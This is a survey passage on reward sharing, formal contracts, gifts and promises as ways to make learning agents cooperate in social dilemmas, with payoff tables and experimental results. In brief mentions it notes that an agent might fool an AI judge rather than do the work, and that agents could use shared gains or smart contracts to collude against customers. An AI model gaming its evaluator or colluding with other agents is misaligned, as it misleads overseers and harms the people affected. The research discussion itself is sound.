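Most simulated worlds are too complicated to write out as a payoff table. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) therefore estimates the self-interest level by experiment. It uses three games from Melting Pot, a collection of simulated worlds for testing groups of agents.

Two of these games involve seven agents that each earn a reward of 1 for every apple they pick. In Commons Harvest, apples grow back faster when more of them are left in a patch, and if the agents pick a patch bare, it never recovers. In Clean Up, apples grow only if the agents keep a nearby river clean enough, and an agent can't pick apples while it is cleaning.

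Each agent had its own neural network and learned from its own reward. The researchers trained one agent alone, then added the others one at a time, without any sharing. Once the group was complete, they lowered the retained share in steps. Each stage lasted 9,000 episodes, or 18 million time steps, and the researchers repeated the whole process with five random seeds. They let the agents become selfish first to make the test hard. If sharing could still make these agents cooperate, its success probably didn't depend on a lucky start.

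In Commons Harvest, groups of two to four agents managed the apples well without sharing, but groups of five to seven stripped the patches and then had nothing left to pick. An agent that takes an apple gets all of it, while the cost of slower regrowth falls on everyone, so each agent bears less of that cost in a larger group. Sharing reversed the collapse, and most of the recovery came in a single step:

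| Retained share | Average total reward, Commons Harvest | Average total reward, Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 208 | |
| 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 524 | 4,289 |
| 0.18 | | 4,313 |

The researchers took the self-interest level to be the largest retained share at which the total reward was not statistically worse than the best total measured. This gave 0.29–0.33 for Commons Harvest and 0.25–0.29 for Clean Up. At a share of 0.29, an agent values an apple it picks itself 2.5 times as much as one another agent picks.

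These estimates are rough because each average comes from only five runs. The Clean Up estimate also depends on the cutoff for statistical significance. The researchers counted a total as worse if the p-value was below 0.1, and at a retained share of 0.29 the p-value was 0.06. With the more common cutoff of 0.05, the Clean Up estimate would also have been 0.29–0.33.

Sharing changed how the agents divided the work as well as how much they earned. In a recording of Clean Up made before the agents shared reward, three agents cleaned the river at the start, left to pick apples as soon as any appeared, and returned only when the apples stopped growing. After training with sharing, one of them cleaned full time, picking no apples and earning all its reward from what the others picked.

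But the agents still did much worse than they could have. In Commons Harvest, a single agent alone collected more apples than all seven did together, even with sharing. When each agent kept a seventh of its reward, they all had the same interest, and all would have gained if one had picked apples while the other six stood in an empty corner, but they never learned to do this. Sharing gave them a reason to want the best result for the group, but they still had to learn how to achieve it.

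### Why sharing did not help in Externality Mushrooms

The third game, Externality Mushrooms, turned out not to be a social dilemma, although it looks like one. Five agents can eat several kinds of mushroom. A red one gives a reward of 1 to the agent that eats it. A green one gives 2, divided equally among all five, so the eater gets only 0.4. A blue one gives 3, divided among the other four. Eating red therefore gives the eater the most immediate reward.

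However, when an agent eats a mushroom, more of the same colour grow, so an agent that eats green ones benefits again when others eat the new ones. Over a whole episode, even a completely selfish agent earns more by eating green mushrooms. The agents had learned this before any sharing, probably because they started in small groups, where each agent gets a larger part of the reward from a green mushroom. When the researchers introduced sharing, the total reward fell slightly.

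To find out why, the researchers mixed more and less cooperative agents in different proportions. Total reward was highest when one of the five agents behaved selfishly, whereas in a social dilemma it would have been highest when all five cooperated. The researchers suggest that sharing reward made it harder for an agent to learn that selfish role.

Agents trained in a full group from the start ate almost nothing but red mushrooms and earned little, though each would have gained by switching to green ones. They behaved like defectors in a social dilemma, but they had failed to learn the benefits of eating green mushrooms because those benefits came too many steps later. A developer who saw only their behaviour might have tried to fix it by sharing rewards. Training the agents in gradually larger groups fixed it without changing their interests.

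### Sharing too much and too little

A developer who controls all the agents can give them a pure common interest with a full team reward, but sharing only part of the reward may work better. Willis and colleagues trained new groups of agents for Commons Harvest and Clean Up, starting from agents that had only ever played alone. Groups with a full team reward learned to cooperate in both games, but groups whose retained share was at the estimated self-interest level did better.

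The likely reason is credit assignment, the problem of working out which actions led to a reward. If seven agents each get a seventh of every apple, an agent that does nothing earns as much as one that works, and its efforts barely affect its reward. It may then learn to be idle, even though its effort would help everyone, including itself. With a larger retained share, its reward depends more on what it does. OpenAI started with low team spirit for a similar reason. But the researchers offer credit assignment only as a possible explanation, and didn't measure whether agents were idle. In their main experiments, moderately lower retained shares also gave totals that did not differ statistically from the best.

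Groups with a retained share slightly above the self-interest level also learned to cooperate, but more slowly. The researchers still recommend the lower share because agents that keep more might get stuck in selfish behaviour. A developer who can choose the agents' starting point may therefore need less sharing than one who must change agents that are already selfish.

Too little sharing can also prevent cooperation, even when agents benefit equally from the final result. The two simulated cooks described earlier saw their score fall almost to zero when only the cook that took a useful step got credit for it. In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, one cook had to pass ingredients across a counter to the other, and each always got half the reward for a delivered soup. Under a reward that a language model helped design, a cook earned 4.5 for putting an ingredient in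 the pot, and its partner earned 1.5. When the researchers gave all 6 to the cook that added the ingredient, the number of useful ingredients that reached the pot fell from 13.8 to 2.1 per episode.

The partner, which supplied the ingredients, would still have earned half the reward for every soup. But a soup requires a long series of correct steps, and cooks that earned reward only for deliveries never learned to make any. The supplier needed an earlier sign that passing ingredients was useful, and a quarter of the credit for each ingredient was enough. Penalties for mistakes were no substitute for this credit. In a trial run that penalised the cooks for making or collecting the wrong soup, they stopped making those mistakes but delivered nothing. When the language model revising the reward added shared credit for ingredients and a small penalty for holding a dish too early, the score rose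 to about 111.

Together, these experiments suggest that a developer should share reward with the agents that helped to earn it. This is easy in the kitchen, where the supplier provides every ingredient. When seven agents pick apples and share reward equally, most of each agent's reward comes from apples it had little to do with, so a large shared component adds noise to its reward.

### When the agents have different owners

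A developer who controls only one agent can still change that agent's objective. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, gave a single agent an objective that included its partners' rewards as well as its own. This made groups more likely to reach good outcomes in Stag Hunts, including in more complex games where the agents learned from images. It could also raise the agent's own reward in the long run.

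The Stag Hunt payoffs above show why. Suppose the first agent values both agents' payoffs equally, so it maximizes their sum. If the second agent cooperates, the sum is 8 when the first cooperates and 3 when it defects. If the second defects, the sum is 3 when the first cooperates and 2 when it defects. The first agent therefore always cooperates, and the selfish second agent does best to cooperate too, getting 4 instead of 3. In the example dilemma, the same change would again make the first agent always cooperate, but the second would defect and get 4, leaving the first with nothing.

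Peysakhovich and Lerer's method is a form of reward shaping, in which a developer adds a term to an agent's reward to encourage certain behaviour. Some other forms penalise agents for earning less than average, which can lead them to punish selfish behaviour. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) combines a concern for others' rewards with a preference for fairness. These methods don't need the other agents' consent, but partners that remain selfish may exploit the agent.

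Sharing actual payoffs is different because owners can agree to it out of self-interest. In the example dilemma, both agents get 1 without an agreement and 3 if each gives away slightly more than a quarter of its payoff, so both have a reason to sign. An agent can also gain by sharing alone. If the first agent promises the second slightly more than a third of its payoff, the second does better to cooperate, because it gives up 1 of its own payoff and receives a little over 1 more from the first. The first agent still defects and earns 4, keeping about 2.67 and giving the second about 1.33. Both do better than under mutual defection, though not as well as if both had shared.

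In some games, agents may not consent to share reward. In Chicken, an agent that expects the other to give way can get 4 by driving straight, so it has no reason to accept a sharing agreement that would give it 3. If each agent expects the other to give way, neither will sign, and they may crash.

Owners also have to enforce the agreement, since an agent that defects alone would rather keep all 4 than hand over a quarter. Willis and colleagues suggest ordinary legal contracts, programs on a blockchain that make payments automatically, or agents that can inspect each other's code before they play. Concern for reputation may also be enough in some settings. Contracts that attach payments to particular actions have to specify those actions. A sharing agreement only sets the fraction to transfer, once, before the game, so someone has to check what each agent earned but not what it did. Agents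 that can't observe one another's rewards need another method, and *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) studies how such agents can cooperate.

Sharing also requires a unit of payoff that every agent values equally. Firms can use money, but the numbers in two separately written reward functions may not be comparable, and the choice of units affects the result. Suppose the second agent's developer doubles every number in its reward function. In the example dilemma, cooperating then lowers that agent's own reward by 2 and still raises the other's by 3, so it cooperates only if it retains less than 3/5 of its reward, rather than less than 3/4 as before. If the developer triples the numbers instead, the agent's cooperation no longer raises the total, and the game stops being a social dilemma. A single developer who trains both agents also faces this problem, but can settle it by choosing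 the units.

Even with a common currency, the parties may disagree about what is fair. Willis and colleagues consider a version of the example dilemma where the first agent's payoffs are about three times as large, so that mutual cooperation earns it 9 and the second agent 3. For cooperation to be dominant, each can keep at most half of its own payoff. If each gives the other half to its partner, both end up with 6. The first agent might object that it brought in most of the total, but if it kept more, it would be tempted to defect. Willis and colleagues suggest giving the excess to a neutral party, called the lawyer, to distribute among the agents that cooperated. The agents could then agree on a different split, such as 8 and 4.

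Willis and colleagues propose that fishing nations exchange part of their profits. Each nation would then gain less from overfishing and more from healthy stocks elsewhere. A quota, by contrast, leaves each nation with an incentive to overfish. Profits at least provide a common unit for the exchange, but the nations would all have to agree to it and be able to verify one another's earnings. The evidence for the idea comes from simulated agents whose rewards the researchers could see and divide as they liked.

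Agents that share their gains may also cooperate in ways that harm other people. For example, if competing firms held a stake in each other's profits, each would have less reason to undercut the others' prices, and their customers would pay more.

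## Binding contracts between learning agents

Under reward sharing, an agent gives away a fixed fraction of its reward, whatever it did to earn it. A contract can instead attach a payment to a particular action, such as picking one of the last apples in a patch. *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) studied what self-interested agents do when they can agree on such payments before they play.

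In this scheme, one agent proposes a contract and any other agent can veto it, in which case they all play the original game. If nobody vetoes it, the contract applies for the whole game and its payments become part of the agents' rewards. The payments can depend on the state of the game and on what each agent does, but they must always add up to zero, so a contract only moves reward between agents.

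### A contract for the example dilemma

Suppose the first agent proposes that if only one of them defects, the defector pays the other 1.5. The payoffs become:

| | Second agent cooperates | Second agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1.5, 2.5 |
| **First agent defects** | 2.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

If the other agent cooperates, an agent now gets 3 by cooperating and 2.5 by defecting. If the other agent defects, the first gets 1.5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperation is therefore the dominant action. Any payment above 1 would make it dominant, because defecting gains an agent 1 in the original game. With a payment of 1.5, the correlation between the agents' payoffs rises from −0.6 to 0.6.

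Selfish agents would sign this contract even if they didn't trust or care about each other, since each expects a payoff of 1 without it and 3 with it. Neither ends up paying anything, because both cooperate.

An agent that would refuse to share its reward may also accept a contract. In Chicken, for example, one agent may refuse to share because it expects the other to give way. The other can propose that they both give way and that it pays the first slightly more than 1. The first then gets slightly more than the 4 it expected from driving straight, and the other keeps almost 2, which is more than it would get by giving way alone. Both can gain because their total reward is highest when both give way.

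### Why every equilibrium has the highest total

Christoffersen and colleagues proved a general result for Markov games, which move through a series of states. In each state the agents act and receive rewards, and the next state depends on the current one and on their actions. Let Rᵢ(s, a) be agent i's reward when the agents take actions a in state s, and let θᵢ(s, a) be what the contract pays it, which is negative if the agent has to pay. Its reward under the contract is then:

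> Rᵢ(s, a) + θᵢ(s, a), where θ₁(s, a) + … + θₙ(s, a) = 0

Suppose that every agent can observe the full state and that the proposer has a rich enough set of contracts to choose from. Let Vᵢ be the total reward that agent i can expect over the whole game, and let W be the highest combined reward the group could achieve by any behaviour. The theorem states that in every subgame-perfect equilibrium:

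> V₁ + … + Vₙ = W

An equilibrium is subgame perfect if no agent could gain by changing its strategy at any point in the game, including points that the agents never reach. This rules out empty threats. In the example dilemma, the second agent could threaten to veto every contract. If the first agent believed this, it might as well propose nothing, and both would defect. That is an ordinary equilibrium, because the second agent never has to carry out its threat. But if the first agent did propose the contract above, the second would lose 2 by vetoing it, so the equilibrium isn't subgame perfect.

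The proof uses what economists call a forcing contract. The proposer picks a plan that achieves the highest total, W, and the contract makes any agent that departs from the plan pay the others a fine. If the fine is large enough, each agent does best by following the plan, whatever the others do.

The proposer can then add fixed payments, which don't depend on anyone's actions and so don't affect what anyone does. Let vⱼ be the reward agent j would get after a veto. The proposer sets the payments so that each other agent gets slightly more than its vⱼ, which is enough to make it accept. The proposer keeps the rest.

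In equilibrium, the proposer must therefore get at least W minus the sum of the other agents' vⱼ, because otherwise it would switch to this contract. Each of the others must get at least vⱼ, because otherwise it would use its veto. Together, these amounts add up to at least W, and no group can get more than W, so the total must be exactly W. (If several agents vote at the same time, the argument also needs each to vote as if its own vote were decisive. Otherwise they might all refuse a good contract because each expects another to veto it.)

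### Who gets the gains

The same reasoning shows that the proposer takes everything the group gains from the contract. In the example dilemma, the first agent could add a fee of 1.9 that the second agent pays whatever happens. Mutual cooperation then gives the first agent 4.9 and the second 1.1. The second still accepts, because it would get only 1 without a contract. As the fee approaches 2, the split approaches 5 and 1.

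This is also why the theorem holds, since an agent that can keep the whole gain wants it to be as large as possible. But Christoffersen and colleagues found that the guarantee can fail if two or more agents can propose contracts. An agent may then steer the game towards states where it would do well if it vetoed another agent's contract, because the others would have to offer it more to get its agreement. This can benefit that agent while lowering the agents' total reward.

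The researchers conclude that a designer who wants a fair division has to limit the payments that contracts can include, which may reduce the total. In the example dilemma, allowing only a fine for defecting doesn't reduce the total. The proposer can't charge a fee, and both agents get 3. Limits do more harm when the agents' situations differ. If cooperation requires one agent to make a sacrifice, a ban on fixed payments could prevent the others from compensating it.

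Even without limits, the weaker agent's share depends on how well it would do without a contract. An agent that others can easily harm has a low vⱼ, so it will accept a bad deal. The theorem guarantees only that signing leaves each agent no worse off than a veto would.

### Testing contracts in five games

The theorem describes what perfectly rational agents would do. To test whether learning agents would do the same, Christoffersen and colleagues trained groups of two, four and eight agents in five games. The researchers chose the type of contract for each game, and the agent proposing the contract chose only the size of the payment.

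| Game | Source of conflict | What the contract pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Each agent gains by defecting | Defectors pay the other agents |
| Public goods | An investment benefits everyone, but the investor pays for it | Agents pay for whatever they fail to invest |
| Harvest | Apples grow back more slowly where few are left | An agent that eats an apple in a sparse area pays the others |
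| Cleanup | Apples grow only if someone cleans the river | The others pay an agent for each piece of waste it removes |
| Emergency Merge | Slow cars are ahead of an ambulance where two lanes merge | The ambulance pays cars that end up behind it, and cars ahead of it pay the ambulance |

Harvest and Cleanup resemble the two apple games described earlier, but the agents received a short list of useful facts, such as the position of the nearest apple, instead of images. In Emergency Merge, the ambulance receives a penalty of 100 for each time step before it reaches the end of the road, while each car receives a penalty of 1. The cars can drive only a quarter as fast as the ambulance. Without payments, no outcome can satisfy everyone, because the cars lose time by letting the ambulance through.

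In the public goods game, an agent that invests 1 pays all of it, and the group equally divides the return of 1.2. If everyone invests 1, each agent makes a profit of 0.2. But an agent gets back only 0.6 from its own investment in a group of two, and 0.15 in a group of eight. To make investing worthwhile, the payment an agent owes for not investing has to exceed 0.4 in a group of two and 0.85 in a group of eight. The proposer could set this payment anywhere up to 1.2, so a contract that made investing worthwhile was always available.

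The researchers compared contracts with three other methods. In separate training, each agent pursued its own reward. In joint training, the agents learned to maximise the group's total. In gifting, agents could hand over reward as they played but couldn't commit to doing so. Each method was run five times per game and group size. The researchers plotted the results but didn't list the totals, so the comparisons below only rank the methods.

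In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents with contracts reached the highest possible total payoff in all three group sizes. Based on the game's payoffs, that total is 4, 16 or 64, depending on group size, compared with 2, 4 or 8 if everyone defects. Separate training and gifting did far worse, and contracts also easily beat both in the public goods game.

But in this version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a total close to the maximum doesn't prove that the whole group cooperated. When a group contains both cooperators and defectors, each defector gets one more than the number of agents and each cooperator gets nothing. Eight agents get a total of 64 if they all cooperate, and 63 if seven defect and one cooperates. The largest fine allowed was 8, which is less than the 9 that a defector gets in a mixed group of eight. With that fine, seven defectors and one cooperator would also be an equilibrium.

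In Harvest and Cleanup, ordinary reinforcement learning often failed to find good contracts. Agents have to learn how to play under a contract before they can tell whether it is worth signing, so their estimates early in training are unreliable and they may reject a good contract.

Christoffersen and colleagues addressed this by splitting training into two stages, a method they call Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning (MOCA). For the first 90% of episodes, the program imposes random contracts and the agents learn how to play under each. It then freezes this behaviour, and the agents spend the remaining 10% learning which contracts to propose and accept. To make it easier to explore different contracts, only two of the other agents vote on each proposal during this second stage.

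With MOCA, contracts did at least as well as joint training in nearly all the Harvest, Cleanup and Emergency Merge experiments, and often much better. The exceptions were Harvest and Cleanup with two agents, who had enough room to avoid each other and so hardly faced a dilemma. In Emergency Merge, ordinary training with contracts worked about as well as MOCA. In larger public goods games, MOCA did worse than both joint training and ordinary training with contracts.

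Selfish agents with contracts can beat agents trained to maximise the total reward. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of joint training, where the number of possible combinations of actions grows exponentially with the number of agents.

The agents were small neural networks in simple games, and the researchers had already worked out which actions caused the trouble, so the agents only had to find the right price for those actions. In Harvest, for example, the researchers defined a sparse area as one with fewer than four other apples within a distance of 5.

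Later work relaxed some of these conditions. In the journal version, *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues (2024) proved that a richer set of contracts leads to higher total reward even when agents can't observe everything. But a richer set is harder to explore, so designers still have to decide how many options to allow. In *Mitigating Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Formal Contracting* (2024), Christoffersen left scaling the method to larger groups for future work.

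Other researchers have changed who writes the contract or what it covers. In *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the party that wants work done learns which outcomes to pay for. Yocum, Christoffersen and colleagues found preliminary evidence in *Mitigating Generative Agent Social Dilemmas* (2023) that contracts help language-model agents in the video game Minecraft. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues found in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) that language-model agents can do better with contracts they negotiate themselves than with ordinary trading.

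### Behaviour that a contract can't cover

A forcing contract works only if someone can detect when an agent departs from the plan. A simulation records every action. But a firm that hires another firm's agent to write software may see the finished code without knowing how carefully the agent tested it.

Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, study contracts that must apply the same rule to different situations because nobody can tell them apart, or because no court or program could verify the difference. If the best action differs between those situations, a single rule will be wrong in some of them. They prove that selfish agents then fall short of the highest total reward under any contract, provided that in some of those situations the best outcome isn't an equilibrium. The result largely follows from this condition, since agents that can't settle on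 the best outcome must get less than the highest total. It is consistent with the contracting theorem because it applies where that theorem's assumptions fail, and Huang and colleagues argue that they usually fail in practice.

To test this, they gave five language models a Prisoner's Dilemma and a Stag Hunt with an added choice between high and low effort. Contracts could depend on whether an agent cooperated but not on its effort. The researchers told some agents to maximise their own payoff and others to maximise the group's total. They also compared contracts that a program enforced with contracts the agents knew nobody would enforce. The scores below are averages across the five models, and 100 is the best possible result for the group.

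| Game and instruction | No contract | Unenforced contract | Enforced contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's Dilemma, own payoff** | 0 | 10 | 39 |
| **Prisoner's Dilemma, group total** | 99.5 | 100 | 99.9 |
| **Stag Hunt, own payoff** | 15 | 17 | 32 |
| **Stag Hunt, group total** | 100 | 99.5 | 97.7 |

Under enforced contracts, the selfish agents cooperated about 82% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but they often chose low effort. Their payoffs were 63% of what the group-minded agents earned without a contract, so the low scores exaggerate their losses. In the ordinary versions of the games, with no hidden effort, the selfish agents came within 16 points of the group-minded ones, a gap that could be due to chance.

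Enforcement helped overall, but not with every model. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with hidden effort, selfish copies of GPT-5.4 scored 0 with an unenforced contract and 42 with an enforced one. GPT-4o barely improved, from 0 to 0.7, and GPT-5.4 Mini scored slightly higher without enforcement (52 against 38). The researchers also made some agents group-minded with a simple instruction. Those agents scored nearly perfectly, which shows the value of changing objectives directly, but the researchers warn that a single selfish agent can exploit such a group.

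### Who would enforce the contract

In Christoffersen and colleagues' framework, agents cannot break a contract, because the program running the game adds each payment to their rewards. Between deployed agents, someone has to collect the money, and losing it has to matter to the agent. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, note that developers typically train agents to pursue narrow goals, such as serving as many customers as possible. Such an agent may have nothing to transfer until someone gives it a budget or a system of credits.

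People usually rely on courts to enforce contracts. *The Agent Economy* (2026) argues that this doesn't work for AI agents, because nobody can sue them and the worst they face for a breach is being shut down. But *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) points out that the people or firms behind an agent may still be liable. A firm that has to pay damages has a reason to train or restrict its agent better, even if legal penalties don't influence the agent itself.

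It can be hard to establish which firm is responsible and for what. Hadfield and Koh note that agents have no equivalent of the identity documents and company registers that courts depend on. One remedy is to register each agent to a person or firm that is liable for everything it does. But the law rarely holds people liable for actions they couldn't foresee or prevent, and an agent told only to make a million dollars could do many things its owner didn't expect. Alternatively, the law could treat agents as legal persons, as it does corporations. An agent would then need its own assets that a court could seize.

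With escrow, a third party holds the money from the start, so nobody has to collect it after a breach. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) describes a system in which a customer locks up the fee before an agent starts work. The agent submits evidence that it has finished, an evaluator checks the evidence, and the system either pays the agent or refunds the customer. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined AI agents registered on a blockchain and found escrow in use alongside direct payments, which reach the agent immediately. Every job in the escrow scheme it examined passed through one shared account, so a flaw in that account could affect all of them.

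For the example dilemma, each agent could deposit 1.5 and forfeit it to the other if it defected alone. Contracts that can fine an agent many times would require larger deposits. In Harvest, an apple is worth 1, but the fine for eating one in a sparse area could be as high as 10, so an agent that ate 50 of them could owe 500. A smaller deposit might still deter it from eating the first few, but once it had lost the deposit, it would have no reason to stop.

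A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can hold the deposits and pay them out when certain conditions are met. *The Agent Economy* describes it as the agreement, the escrow agent and the court in one. This works well if a computer can check the result, such as by verifying a proof that an agent completed a calculation. But as *Designing Inclusive Crypto-Asset Dispute Resolution* (2026) points out, smart contracts generally can't interpret ambiguous circumstances or reconsider unfair results. They can't judge the quality of complex work either, so *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) suggests having an AI judge decide whether it meets the terms. Both parties then have to trust the judge, and an agent may find it easier to fool the judge than to do the work. *Agent TCP/IP* (2025) proposes combining the code with a legal agreement, so that a party can go to court over breaches that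 the code can't detect.

The theorem counts only the rewards of the agents in the game, so two sellers' agents could use a contract to punish whichever of them cut its prices. A court would normally treat such an agreement as void, but a smart contract would enforce it.

Ciliberto and colleagues come closest to making breach impossible. In their design, an agent works inside a program called the Airlock, which controls the agent's access to tools such as payments and email. Before each action, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action complies with the contract, and the Airlock blocks the action if the proof fails. A fine can only deter a breach, so blocking it beforehand matters when money can't undo the harm.

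In their example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights in hotels and obtain a visa. The contract limits spending to €2,000, requires hotels with a rating of at least 7 out of 10, and allows the agent to send the family's passport only to the consulate. When the agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, the Airlock refuses because the hotel has no rating. The agent asks for one, and the hotel gets a 5. The Airlock also holds a €300 fee, which the agency receives once its agent proves that it has booked the hotels and obtained the visa. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets the fee back.

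The parties have to trust the Airlock's software and its descriptions of what each tool does, but not the agent itself. They also have to trust whoever rates the hotels, which in the example is an AI model that both parties chose in advance. And they have to write down what they want precisely enough for a computer to check. The family's contract excludes hotels rated below 7, but the agent can still choose whichever remaining hotel pays the agency the most.

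## Payments promised by one agent or by an outsider

A contract takes effect only if every party accepts it, but an agent can pay another without anyone's agreement. It can hand over reward during the game or announce in advance what it will pay for. Someone outside the game can also promise payments.

### Gifts

In *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lupu and Precup (2020) added an action that lets agents give reward to others nearby. In the zero-sum version, the giver loses what the recipients gain.

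Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, proved that zero-sum gifts don't change the equilibria of a game that agents play only once, as long as the agents don't randomise. Everyone moves at the same time, so nobody can respond to a gift, and an agent that drops the gift from its plan is better off by the size of the gift. In the example dilemma, an agent that gives away 1 ends up with 1 less whatever the other does, and both agents still defect. If the agents play repeatedly, they can make their behaviour depend on whether they received a gift, and new equilibria may then appear.

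When a game has several equilibria, gifts can still affect which one learning agents reach. Wang and colleagues tested this in a Stag Hunt, where two agents get 2 each if they hunt together and an agent that forages gets 1. An agent that hunts alone is injured, and the researchers varied how badly. They trained agents 1,024 times on each version, with and without the option of giving the other agent 10.

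| Payoff for hunting alone | How likely the partner must be to hunt before hunting pays | Both hunt, without gifts | Both hunt, with gifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 75% | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| −6 | 88% | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| −10 | 92% | 0% | 19.0% |

The researchers think that gifts early in training make up for the losses of hunting alone, so agents take longer to give up on hunting. A gift in this game doesn't depend on what the recipient does, so it can only change what the agents learn during training, not make hunting a better choice than foraging. In the least risky version, gifts did slight harm, perhaps because the extra actions made exploration harder. Even with gifts, about four in five pairs ended up foraging.

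Lupu and Precup also found that zero-sum gifts sped up learning in a version of the Harvest game described earlier. Ten agents picked apples, and each could fire a beam that removed another from the game for 25 time steps. Without gifts, the agents stripped the patches bare for a long period of training, then recovered by learning to remove each other, which left fewer agents picking. Agents that could give zero-sum gifts barely suffered this collapse and reached their best performance nearly 2,000 training episodes earlier, by which time they had almost stopped giving.

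Generosity was probably only part of the reason. The training method forced agents to take random actions, including gifts, and an agent lost reward by giving only if another agent was in range. Agents therefore had an extra reason to remove anyone in front of them, and they learned to aim the beam before they needed it to protect the apples. The researchers also gave some agents a separate budget for gifts, so that giving didn't reduce their own reward. Those agents collapsed just as badly as agents without gifts.

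### Learning what to pay for

Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, explain why agents rarely discover useful gifts by ordinary reinforcement learning. This method credits an action only with reward that follows in the same episode. But a gift changes the recipient's behaviour only after the recipient has learned from it, which usually takes many episodes, so the giver's learning algorithm does not credit the gift with the eventual benefit.

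Their method, Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), gives each agent a separate network that decides how much to pay the others for what they do. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agents play, and each pays the others according to its current network.
2. Each agent adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward, including the payments it received.
3. The agents play again with their new behaviour.
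4. Each agent works out how its payments changed what the others learned, and adjusts its payments to increase its own task reward, minus a charge for what it paid.

The researchers illustrate this with a game called Escape Room. An agent gets 10 points for leaving through a door, but the door opens only while another agent pulls a lever, which loses that agent 1 point. Agents without payments never solved the game. Agents with an ordinary gift action sometimes did, but their results varied widely between runs. Pairs of LIO agents came close to the highest possible total, 9, with one agent paying the other to pull the lever. In the river-cleaning game described earlier, one of two LIO agents specialised in cleaning, while the other picked nearly all the apples and paid the cleaner. Together they collected almost as much as agents trained centrally to maximise the total. Late in training,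 the paying agent also paid for cleaning attempts that missed the waste, probably because its partner had stopped missing and it no longer had to tell successful attempts from failed ones.

LIO agents have to observe the other agents' actions and rewards, and to know that the others learn by reinforcement. Recipients cannot refuse a payment. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) points out that LIO also does not take payments out of the giver's own reward. In that paper's method, each agent decides how much of its own reward to give away.

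Two LIO agents learned to cooperate in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. But when Yang and colleagues paired one with an ordinary learner, the LIO agent defected and paid its partner to cooperate. The example dilemma shows why this is attractive to the payer. If it defects and offers slightly more than 1 for cooperating, its partner does better by accepting. The payer then keeps almost 3, nearly as much as under mutual cooperation, and its partner gets slightly more than 1. In some other dilemmas, the payer does better than under mutual cooperation.

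### Promises that undo cooperation

*Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2000) studies games in which both players can make such promises. Before the game, each player announces what it will pay the other for each combination of actions. The promises are binding and visible to everyone, and the recipient cannot refuse them. The published version (2005) shows that these promises can fail to produce the best total outcome, even when everyone has complete information and making promises is free. Many economists, following Ronald Coase, had expected this kind of bargaining to succeed, because those who gain from an action can compensate whoever loses from it.

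One of their examples is a Prisoner's Dilemma about a public good. Each agent can pay 5 to provide a unit of something that both enjoy. The first unit is worth 4 to each of them and the second is worth 3.

| | Second agent contributes | Second agent doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent contributes** | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| **First agent doesn't** | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose each agent promises to pay the other 2.5 if it alone fails to contribute. An agent that doesn't contribute when the other does then gets 1.5 instead of 4, and contributing becomes the dominant action for both. A jointly accepted contract with these payments would solve the problem, and the separate promises seem to solve it too.

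But each agent controls its own promise. The first agent can drop its promise and instead offer to pay the second 1.1 for contributing alone. If the second agent's promise still stands, the payoffs become:

| | Second agent contributes | Second agent doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent contributes** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **First agent doesn't** | 2.9, 0.1 | 0, 0 |

The second agent now earns more by contributing, whether the first agent contributes (2 instead of 1.5) or not (0.1 instead of 0). The first agent can therefore contribute nothing and earn 2.9 instead of 2, which reduces their combined payoff from 4 to 3.

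The second agent can't prevent this with a better promise. The first agent can promise to hand back whatever the second promises to pay, which restores the original game, and then add its offer of slightly more than 1. Each agent can get almost 3 this way against any fixed promise by the other. If both contribute, they get only 4 in total, so at least one of them always has a reason to change its promise.

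The same trick doesn't help the first agent in the example dilemma. It would again have to pay slightly more than 1, leaving it with slightly less than the 3 it already gets from mutual cooperation. When each agent promises to pay 1.5 if it defects alone, neither can do better by changing its promise, so both still cooperate.

In a symmetrical two-agent dilemma, the agent that changes its promise can secure almost:

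> lone defector's payoff − (payoff from mutual defection − lone cooperator's payoff)

The part in brackets is what the promising agent has to pay the other for cooperating alone. In the public-goods game, this leaves the promising agent with 4 − (0 + 1) = 3, which is more than the 2 it gets from mutual contribution. In the example dilemma, it is left with 4 − (1 − 0) = 3, the same as it gets from mutual cooperation. Cooperation fails when the first agent's switch to cooperating adds more to the group's total than the second agent's. In the public-goods game, the first contribution adds 3 and the second adds only 1, while in the example dilemma each switch adds 2. One-sided promises are therefore riskiest where a single cooperator can produce most of the benefit, because each agent would rather pay the other to cooperate than cooperate as well.

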